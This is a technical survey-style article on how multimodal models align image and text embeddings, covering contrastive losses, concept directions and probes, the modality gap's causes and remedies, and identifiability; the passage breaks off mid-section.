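# Decomposing Image–Text Alignment in Multimodal Models into Interpretable Visual and Textual Representations

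## How images and text are placed in one space

A multimodal model uses one or more neural networks to handle more than one kind of input, or modality. The modalities here are images and text. Many such models turn a photograph and a sentence into vectors of the same length in a joint embedding space. In this space, a photograph of a dog is closer to the words "a photo of a dog" than to the words for a bus. This correspondence is called image–text alignment. Decomposing it means breaking it into parts that a person can understand, such as "dog", "grass" or "running", and working out whether each part comes from the image side, the text side or both.

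An embedding is the vector that a model computes for an input, usually a list of several hundred numbers or more. To compare two embeddings, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most models in this field rescale every embedding to length 1, so only direction matters and the cosine equals the dot product.

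### The dual encoder

A dual encoder has one network for images and another for text. According to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), training both on large, noisy collections of image–text pairs has become the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual representations. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first tried training a network to write each image's caption word for word, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Learning became another four times as efficient when they replaced word prediction with the easier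 task of picking out the right caption as a whole.

Training runs in batches of *N* image–caption pairs. The image encoder computes a vector for each picture and the text encoder a vector for each caption. A linear map then carries each vector into the joint space, where the model rescales it to length 1. The model next computes the cosine $s_{ij}$ between every image *i* and every caption *j*, which gives an *N* × *N* table with the true pairs on its diagonal. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

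$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for image *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption *i*. The temperature τ sets how sharply these probabilities respond to differences in cosine, and a low temperature magnifies small differences. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) notes that τ starts at 0.07 and converges to 0.01.

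*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a later dual encoder from Google DeepMind. SigLIP replaces the competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each of the *N*² image–caption combinations. Its loss is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)\big)$, where σ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is +1 for true pairs and −1 for all others, and *t* and *b* are a learned scale and bias. For each image, both losses treat every caption in the batch other than its own as wrong. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is noisy, since a batch can easily contain two photographs of dogs.

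A trained dual encoder can sort images into categories without having seen labelled examples of them. The user embeds a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. CLIP used this method to match the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 image classifier, without any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

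### What the loss rewards

Take a batch of two pairs: a photograph of a dog with its caption, and a photograph of a bus with its caption. Each photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, and τ is 0.01. Dividing by τ turns these cosines into 30 and 20, so the probability of the right caption is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995$$

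By symmetry, the probability is the same for both images and both captions, so the loss is −log 0.99995, or about 0.000045, and further training on this batch could barely reduce it. Yet the matching caption, with a cosine of 0.30, is still about 73 degrees from the image, compared with 78 degrees for the wrong caption. At a temperature of 1, the same four cosines would give a loss of 0.64, only slightly better than the 0.69 from random guessing.

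Adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change the loss, because the added factor cancels from each fraction. Matched and unmatched cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 therefore give the same loss as 0.30 and 0.20. The margin between them matters, and it has to be wider for larger batches. If the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 and 32,767 wrong ones have 0.20, the right one still ranks first, but its probability falls to about 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.91. Widening the margin from 0.10 to 0.15 brings the loss down to 0.01. A model is therefore well aligned, in the sense that the training enforces, when it ranks true partners above the rest, even if the vectors of an image and its caption are not close.

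The figures in the example are realistic for CLIP. On COCO, a widely used set of photographs with human-written captions, *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean cosine of about 0.30 for matched pairs, with roughly 92 per cent below 0.35. For mismatched pairs, *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) reports a mean of 0.178 over 22,200 combinations, all from construction safety. Even a wrong description in that field shares much of its content with the picture, so unrelated pairs from the web may well score lower.

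CLIP can match images with their texts even when the two kinds of embedding are widely separated. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured CLIP on LAION, a collection of image–text pairs from the web. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.72 apart, a separation researchers call the modality gap. In batches of 256 pairs, CLIP still ranked the true partner first 97 per cent of the time.

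"Alignment" also has a looser sense, in which images and captions have the same neighbourhoods, so that pictures of skiing cluster together just as sentences about skiing do. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, showed how much the two senses can differ. They rotated all the text embeddings of a SigLIP model and left the image embeddings unchanged. Neighbourhoods stayed exactly the same, but the share of items whose true partner ranked first fell by 47.2 percentage points. In another test, on 22 models, they gave every photograph the caption of a similar photograph. Agreement between neighbourhoods kept about three quarters of its advantage over random pairing, while top-ranked retrieval kept about a tenth. A decomposition that recovers only "skiing" could therefore account for most of the agreement between neighbourhoods without explaining why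 a particular skiing photograph goes with its caption.

### Generative vision-language models

A dual encoder scores how well an image and a text match, but it cannot generate text. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) distinguishes dual encoders from models that join an image encoder to a text generator and from models that use a single transformer for everything. Most interpretability work on models other than dual encoders studies those that join an image encoder to a large language model, which later sections call generative vision-language models.

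Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual construction. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, often a single linear layer or a small network, maps each of these vectors to the width that the language model expects. The results are visual tokens. They go into the language model in front of the vectors for the words of the user's instruction, and from there on every layer processes both together, so that the positions holding text can draw on the positions holding image patches. Training minimises the next-word loss over the words $y_t$ of a reference caption:

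$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the words before position *t*. In the basic version only the connector learns, and the image encoder and the language model keep the weights they already had.

Models that connect an image encoder to a language model often take that encoder from a dual encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders, and those from SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, took the top nine places. Training the encoder with text beforehand helps but isn't essential. Krojer and colleagues also fitted connectors to DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images alone. The resulting models could write captions, which an automatic judge scored at 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for models built on CLIP or SigLIP.

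Alignment is less direct here than in a dual encoder. The next-word loss falls whenever the language model can use a visual token to predict the next word, whatever form the token takes. The loss does not compare images with captions or reward visual tokens for resembling word vectors.

### Concepts as directions, and probes

The contrastive loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosines. Rotating all the image and text embeddings together does not change these cosines, so the loss gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything. Researchers instead look for concept directions, which are vectors at any angle to the axes that each stand for one concept.

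Behind this search is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Dhimoïla and colleagues use, an embedding is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\mathbf{d}_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

The directions $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_K$ form a dictionary, and the weight $a_k$ is how strongly concept *k* is active in this input. *K* can be far larger than the number of dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more at nearly right angles, and these interfere little with one another if few are active at once.

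The idea that an embedding is a sum of directions that stand for concepts is an assumption. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) support it in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* by noting that earlier researchers had read many features out of neural networks with linear methods, and that these networks perform largely linear operations. But an algorithm that fits such sums will return a set of directions for any cloud of vectors, even one that no network organised by concept, so the fit alone does not confirm the hypothesis.

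A probe is a more targeted tool, a simple classifier or readout that tests what one can recover from a model's internal vectors. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects its vectors for inputs with known labels (dog or no dog, for instance), and fits a classifier to them, usually a linear one. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form. Mager and colleagues trained one probe to tell image embeddings from text embeddings and others to name the objects in the picture, and made sure that none of them influenced the model's training. Some probes need no labels. Krojer and colleagues describe comparing a visual token with a language model's own word vectors as an unsupervised version of linear probing. Success with either kind of probe does not prove that the model itself uses the information.

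### Three senses of decomposition

Researchers use "decomposing alignment" for at least three different undertakings, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

One is to split embeddings into concept directions. Suppose the image embedding is $\sum_k a_k\mathbf{d}_k$ and the text embedding is $\sum_l b_l\mathbf{d}_l$. Their similarity then splits as well:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} \approx \sum_{k}\sum_{l} a_k\,b_l\,(\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{d}_l)$$

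If "dog" has a single direction for both modalities, with weight 0.6 in the image and 0.5 in the caption, it adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the cosine. If pictured dogs and written dogs have separate directions with a cosine of 0.8 between them, they add 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. The central dispute in this field is whether real models use shared or separate directions, and whether the data can show which.

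Another task is to find which components add a concept to the model's output. A transformer builds its output by summing contributions from many layers and the attention heads inside them, so one can look for the heads that contribute the dog direction and the layers where they do so. A dictionary fitted to the finished embeddings cannot identify these heads or layers.

The remaining sense of decomposition applies to a model that answers questions about a picture and a text together, and it classifies the information behind each answer by which input supplies it. Information is redundant when either input alone would supply it, as when a photograph of a yellow banana comes with the words "a ripe yellow banana" and the question is what colour the banana is. It is unique when only one input supplies it, and synergistic when it can be obtained only from both together. For example, it takes both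 the caption "lovely weather" and the photograph of a flooded street below it to show that the caption is sarcastic. This kind of analysis does not require finding any concept directions.

### When a concept fires and what it carries

Much of the disagreement in later sections depends on a distinction that Dhimoïla and colleagues draw explicitly between when a concept is active and what information it carries. A concept is unimodal if it activates for only one modality and bimodal if it activates for both. In either case, the information it carries can be modality-specific or cross-modal. A direction that responds to badly cropped photographs activates only for images, and its content is specific to images. The separate direction for pictured dogs in the example above also activates only for images, but its content is cross-modal because it helps to match the photograph with captions about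 dogs.

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure how much a concept fires on images relative to text by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A concept that averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on text gets a modality score of 0.9, and a score near 0.5 marks a bimodal concept. A concept's content is harder to measure than its firing, because one has to examine where its direction points or how removing it affects retrieval.

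The same concept can appear unimodal by one of the two measures and cross-modal by the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of concepts from the embeddings themselves, on four models and found that almost all the concepts fired for a single modality. Yet many of these concepts were nearly at right angles to the subspace that separates images from text, and the researchers conclude that they encode largely cross-modal meaning. Dhimoïla and colleagues changed the training to favour concepts with similar activity in both modalities. In the resulting dictionaries, the bimodal concepts carried the cross-modal information, and removing the unimodal ones did little harm to retrieval.

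## Why image and text embeddings stay apart

The modality gap, the separation of images and texts into different regions of the joint space, appears in almost every trained dual encoder. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it its name and found it in CLIP and also in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. For *n* image embeddings $\mathbf{x}_i$ with mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, and their text embeddings $\mathbf{y}_i$ with mean $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$, they define the gap vector as the difference between the two means:

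$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}$$

The length of this vector is the usual measure of the gap. For CLIP it was 0.82 on 5,000 photographs and captions from COCO.

### What the distance between means leaves out

The average squared distance between an image and its own caption splits exactly into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_i)-\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert^2$$

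A matched pair with CLIP's typical cosine of 0.30 has a squared distance of 2(1 − 0.30) = 1.40. The offset that all pairs share contributes 0.82², or 0.67, slightly less than half of this. The remainder differs from pair to pair, and the distance between means does not measure it. *COMET* (2026), which studies audio–text models, describes earlier work that treats this remainder as random noise.

The measure also does not capture the shape of the two clouds. Suppose the images lie evenly around one circle and the texts around another, both centred on the origin. Both means are zero, so the measured gap is zero even if the circles share no points. Real embeddings differ in shape. Mager and colleagues cite work that places CLIP's images and texts on two distinct ellipsoidal shells.

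Researchers therefore also measure linear separability, which is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the relative modality gap, which compares the distance between matching images and texts with the distances among images and among texts. The same distance between matching pairs therefore gives a larger relative gap in a model whose embeddings are tightly packed.

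### Two encoders, two starting points

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the networks' state before training. They took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks and found that the average cosine between embeddings from the same network ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Vectors spread evenly over the sphere would average about 0, so each network's embeddings occupied only a narrow cone. Untrained networks had even narrower cones. The average cosine was 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights, and the cone remained when the inputs were random noise. Non-linear steps between layers appear to produce the cone, since the average cosine in small random networks rose quickly with depth when the layers included such steps and barely changed without them.

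Each set of random weights also gives a different cone. When Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times, they got 25 separate clusters from the same data. A dual encoder contains two networks with their own random weights, so its image and text embeddings are already separate before training.

To find out why training doesn't bring CLIP's image and text embeddings together, the researchers moved them towards each other along the gap vector, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. This rise disappeared at higher temperatures, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a simulation with six pairs on a sphere, the rise appeared only if two images each lay closer to the other's caption than to their own. *Explaining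 and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) mathematically analyses how training moves the embeddings and also finds that temperature and mismatched pairs influence the gap.

Liang and colleagues then trained two models from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. In the ordinary model, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. It still grew to 0.75. The starting cones therefore make the final gap larger, but the loss creates a substantial gap even when the embeddings start close together.

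*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how an initial gap can survive training. The loss gradient pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from all images, in proportion to the probabilities in the loss. Suppose that all images have the same coordinate *a* along some direction and all texts have the same coordinate *b*. If the probabilities that the images assign to each text add up to 1, the pull and the push along that direction cancel. Training then aligns the pairs in every other direction and leaves the difference *a* − *b* unchanged.

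Two theorems make this precise. If the two modalities start as tight clusters far apart, the first training steps flatten each cluster along the line between them. Once the clusters are flat, if the probabilities stay balanced at every later step, training ends with the same gap vector for every image–text pair, perpendicular to the variation within each modality. The balance condition is strong, and in the researchers' simulations it failed early in training and held approximately later.

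### A gap between two image encoders

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the suspected causes together. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained the model on pairs of identical photographs, so there was only one modality and no pair was mismatched. They also shifted the second encoder's embeddings onto the first's before training. After 1,200 passes through 2,048 photographs, the loss had fallen from 4.83 to 0.00, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' outputs apart had risen from 50 to 100 per cent.

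However, the means were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.82 in CLIP. The experiment shows that contrastive training can separate two sets of embeddings that don't differ in content, but it doesn't reproduce CLIP's large offset. It also shows that two sets can be separated even when their means are close together.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that image and text embeddings must partly separate if every matched pair has a positive cosine, every mismatched pair has a negative one, and there are at least *d* + 2 pairs in *d* dimensions. Some flat boundary through the origin then has all the images on one side and all but at most *d* of the texts on the other. Complete overlap is impossible because, if every image coincided with its caption, all the captions would have to make obtuse angles with one another, and at most *d*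 + 1 vectors can do that in *d* dimensions. SigLIP 2 meets the condition on the number of pairs, with about a thousand dimensions and ten billion training pairs.

Bangachev and colleagues found that image and text embeddings were perfectly linearly separable in all eight SigLIP models they tested on ImageNet. But those models don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because at least 5 per cent of mismatched pairs had positive cosines in each model. CLIP is further from meeting them, since the mismatched construction photographs and descriptions from the previous section had a mean cosine of 0.178.

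Mager and colleagues concentrate on temperature. When τ approaches zero, the loss for image *i* is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j s_{ij} - s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is again the cosine between image *i* and caption *j*. The loss is zero if the right caption ranks first. If a wrong caption beats it by 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the loss is 10. Moving all the cosines halfway towards their mean leaves the ranking as it was but cuts the loss to 5. When all captions have nearly the same cosine with an image, Mager and colleagues argue, they form a tight cluster at a distance from it, and this is the modality gap.

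The result assumes that the model cannot rank every pair correctly, however long it trains. Under that assumption, shrinking the differences between cosines lowers the loss at very low temperatures. This doesn't prove that every minimum of the loss has a gap, and the approximation stops being accurate once the differences are as small as the temperature τ. If all the cosines were equal, the model would do no better than chance, with a loss of log *N* for a batch of *N* pairs.

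Mager and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature on handwritten digits. They gave two image encoders identical initial weights and trained them on differently distorted copies of the same digits. At a temperature of 0.01, their mean embeddings ended 0.75 apart, and a probe could always tell which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07, and above that temperature the probe did little better than chance. Fahim and colleagues' model, trained on identical photographs, had no ranking errors left and a very small offset. Both results would make sense if ranking errors drive the offset, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

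### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the training data. A photograph shows a dog's breed, its collar, the weather and the state of the lawn, while the caption may read only "a dog on grass". The image alone doesn't determine which of these details the caption will mention, which limits how closely the image encoder can match the caption's embedding. They argue that once training reaches that limit, it can reduce the loss further only by moving images away from the wrong captions, which pushes the modalities apart.

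They tested this on synthetic pictures of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the pictures the same and changed how many of these attributes the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and when the captions named every attribute, training closed even a large initial gap. The researchers then trained CLIP models on 12 million web images, using either full captions or captions with half or three quarters of the text removed. The gap was again smaller with fuller captions. These results are direct evidence that missing information affects the size of the gap, but the experiments with two image encoders show that a gap also forms without it.

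Chowers and colleagues question whether missing information causes the gap at all. They consider two images that share one caption, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ as the distances from the caption to each image. From the image side, the two copies of the caption are indistinguishable, so the probability is always ½. From the text side, the probability of choosing the first image is

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_1}}{e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}}$$

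and the text side's loss is −½[log *p* + log(1 − *p*)], which is smallest at *p* = ½. Chowers and colleagues conclude that the only minimum puts all three points in the same place, with no gap.

Coinciding points minimise this loss, but so does any arrangement in which the caption is equally far from both images, because the probability is then ½ whether that distance is 0 or 1. The published derivation misses these other minima because its derivative counts only one of the loss's two identical logarithmic terms. So the calculation shows that a shared caption doesn't force a gap, but closing a gap doesn't by itself lower the loss either. The example also includes no captions that belong to other pictures, so it can't test Schrodi and colleagues' account, which depends on images moving away from such captions.

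Schrodi and colleagues also compared the mean of each CLIP embedding coordinate for images and for texts to find where the gap lies. Most means were similar, but a few differed enormously. Two of these coordinates were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. These coordinates varied a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other.

### When a constant offset is harmless

If the gap were exactly the same vector for every pair, it would often make no difference. Take a text query **t** and add a constant vector **c** to every image:

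$$\mathbf{t}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

The extra term is the same for every image, so the ranking of the images stays the same. When an image is the query and the texts are the candidates, the scores become

$$(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{t}_j = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}_j + \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{t}_j$$

Now the extra term can differ from text to text. The order of two texts is guaranteed to stay the same only if **c** · (**t**ⱼ − **t**ₖ) = 0, meaning that **c** is orthogonal to the difference between their embeddings. Suppose a dog photograph scores 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with "bus". If **c** adds −0.10 to the first score and 0.05 to the second, they become 0.20 and 0.25, and the photograph now scores higher with "bus".

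Rescaling the shifted images to length 1 can change the text query's ranking as well. If two images score 0.40 and 0.38 after the shift and have lengths of 1.10 and 1.00, rescaling changes their scores to 0.36 and 0.38, which reverses their order. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the shifted images have the same length. Chowers and colleagues prove a similar result for ranking by Euclidean distance, where the nearest neighbours stay the same if the shift is orthogonal to the differences within the shifted modality.

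Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured how close CLIP comes to this ideal. The gaps for individual COCO pairs had an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean gap vector. When the researchers averaged images and captions by object category, the cosine rose to 0.94, so the gap is much closer to constant across categories than across individual pairs. The image embeddings' deviations from their mean were very nearly orthogonal to the gap vector, with an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Multiplied by an offset of 0.82, a cosine of 0.06 can change a score by about 0.05, half the margin between the right and the wrong caption in the previous section's example.

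Zhang and colleagues use this geometry to explain why a classifier trained on images also works on text. A linear classifier scores an embedding by its dot product with a weight vector **w**. If a caption's embedding differs from its image's embedding by the gap **g**, their scores differ by **w** · **g**, which is zero when **w** is orthogonal to **g**. They prove that a common kind of linear classifier learns a **w** orthogonal to the gap if the gap is constant and orthogonal to the image embeddings, and these embeddings have zero mean in the remaining directions.

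In practice the transfer was only partial. A classifier trained to recognise 80 kinds of object scored 67.9 per cent on images and 54.3 per cent on captions, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Subtracting each modality's mean raised the caption score to 61.7 per cent and barely changed the image score. Some of the remaining gap is expected, because captions don't mention every object in the picture.

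### What happens when researchers close the gap

A constant offset does the most harm when one search covers both images and texts, because it lowers every image's similarity to a text query but not the texts' similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* by replacing documents in a text collection with screenshots of the same text. They scored the top ten results by relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP scored 0.22 when all the documents were text, 0.02 when 99 per cent were screenshots and 0.36 when all were screenshots. At 99 per cent, the few remaining text documents ranked at the top regardless of relevance. Subtracting each modality's mean embedding largely removed the dip, and it improved scores on the researchers' own mixed-search benchmark by up to 26 percentage points.

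Shifting the means has small and inconsistent effects on tasks that compare images only with texts. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent. For every racial group tested, widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also reduced the share of portraits that CLIP matched with offensive labels.

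Deleting coordinates is more destructive. Schrodi and colleagues set CLIP's coordinates to zero one after another, starting with those whose means differed most between images and texts, and rescaled the rest. The gap closed, but performance fell sharply and recovered only in part. They also argue that no simple shift can bring the modalities into full agreement, because images and texts order their neighbours differently. For 100 ImageNet categories, the two modalities ordered about half of all pairs of neighbours differently, as unrelated rankings would. This count includes distant categories as well as close ones, so it may understate how well the nearest neighbours agree. Dhimoïla and colleagues close the gap more selectively by removing unimodal concepts, as a later section describes.

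Comparisons across models are hard to interpret. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps between image and text embeddings performed slightly better, if there was any relation at all. But larger models also tended to perform better, and when they controlled for size and similar factors, smaller gaps went with better performance.

Closing the gap has a clearer benefit for robustness, which Chowers and colleagues define as the chance that an image keeps the same nearest text after random noise changes the text embeddings. The noise affects the comparison between two texts in proportion to the image's distance from the centre of the texts. Moving the modalities together in a direction orthogonal to the differences between texts shortens that distance without changing the noise-free comparison. In experiments on several models, robustness rose steadily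 as the gap closed, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also reduced the effect of storing embeddings at low numerical precision and of rewording the answers to questions about pictures. The method uses only the part of the gap vector that is orthogonal to the texts, so it helps little when that part is small.

Another option is to change the training. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and swapped the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch, so that the model sometimes had to tell an image apart from other images. This removes the advantage of keeping the modalities apart. They compared this method with the ordinary loss, with a version that raised the temperature, and with the extra loss terms that Fahim and colleagues had proposed to spread embeddings over the sphere and draw matching pairs together.

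| Training method | Distance between means | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, temperature about 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra spreading and alignment terms | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs exchanged | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

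The size of the gap is a poor guide to a model's quality. The methods with a gap of 0.12 differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, and the method with the smallest gap performs worst on both tasks. But good retrieval doesn't require a large gap, since exchanging 1 per cent of pairs removed most of the gap without reducing retrieval accuracy.

### Defect or useful information

Chowers and colleagues regard the gap as a defect for anyone who wants a robust model, and Mager and colleagues call it a failure of the contrastive loss at low temperatures. Bangachev and colleagues instead consider it natural for images and texts to occupy different parts of the space, because the two contain different information.

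Schrodi and colleagues suggest a more specific use. When captions are vague, a model should be less certain which one belongs to an image. Training can lower its certainty by raising the temperature, which affects all inputs alike, or by changing the embeddings, which can affect each input differently. To test this, they took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter of their length. The gap grew much more when the temperature was fixed than when it was learnable, while the model's uncertainty reached a similar level. They don't claim that the gap itself causes the uncertainty, since both may result from the same changes to the embeddings.

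Separating the offset from the variation around it makes these views easier to reconcile. A vector that is the same for every image indicates only that the input is an image, so subtracting it loses little information. The coordinates that separate the modalities also vary from one input to another, and this variation may describe something that only one modality contains. It remains after subtracting a mean but is lost if the coordinate is deleted.

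## What paired data can and cannot determine

Removing the offset between images and texts leaves the variation within each modality, which researchers want to split into concepts. A set of concepts is identifiable if the training data and the objective allow only that set, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the concepts. If many different sets fit equally well, researchers cannot tell which one is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

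### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, one for "dog" and one for "grass". A photograph has the embedding **x** = (0.8, 0.6) and its caption has **y** = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, half of it from "dog" and half from "grass". Now rotate both embeddings by the same matrix:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\mathbf{x}=(0,\,1),\qquad R\mathbf{y}=(-0.28,\,0.96)$$

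The similarity is still 0.96, as it must be after a joint rotation, but all of it now comes from one coordinate. Someone who treated each coordinate as a concept would attribute the match to two concepts before the rotation and one after. The "dog" direction still exists, at (0.6, 0.8), but the loss does not distinguish it from any other direction.

There is more freedom before the model rescales its embeddings to length 1. One can then apply any invertible matrix *A* to the images and its inverse transpose to the texts, because

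$$(A\mathbf{x})\cdot(A^{-\top}\mathbf{y})=\mathbf{x}^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

For example, let *A* add the second coordinate to the first. The photograph becomes (1.4, 0.6), the caption becomes (0.6, 0.2), and their dot product is again 0.84 + 0.12 = 0.96. But the direction for dogs in images stays at (1, 0), while the direction for dogs in text moves from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away. Without rescaling, the similarities therefore don't even determine whether a concept has one direction for both modalities or two.

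Rescaling rules out this particular *A*, since the new vectors have lengths 1.52 and 0.63 and their cosine is 0.997 instead of 0.96. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if two models of the same dimension give the same similarities on a suitable set of images and texts, their image embeddings differ by some matrix *A* and their text embeddings by its inverse transpose. If all embeddings also have length 1 and the images are varied enough, *A* must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and the same *A* applies to both modalities. Enough variety requires at least *d*(*d* + 1)/2 images in *d* dimensions, which is 3 in the example above and 131,328 in 512 dimensions.

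Paired data do determine the similarities themselves, at least in an ideal model. The contrastive loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(\text{image},\text{text})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{text})}+C$$

where *C* is a constant. The fraction compares how often an image and a text occur together with how often they would do so by chance. A real model can only approximate this optimum, because its cosines are bounded and it has a limited number of dimensions.

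Separately trained models come fairly close to the predicted relationship. Gupta and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP trained on LAION, with SigLIP and with FLAVA. They subtracted the mean embeddings and fitted a rotation between models using photographs of cats and dogs. The rotation raised the cosine between two models' embeddings of the same photograph from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and it also sharply improved the match between their text embeddings. More flexible maps fitted the images better but transferred poorly to the texts. These results suggest that separately trained models largely agree on how images and texts are arranged relative to one another, although their coordinate axes are arbitrary.

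### Recovering the shared factors as a block

The rotation example concerns the model's embeddings. Another line of research starts from the hidden factors that produced the images and captions, and asks which of these a model can recover. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, describe each pair as

$$\text{image}=f_1(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{s},\mathbf{m}_1),\qquad \text{caption}=f_2(\mathbf{c},\tilde{\mathbf{s}},\mathbf{m}_2)$$

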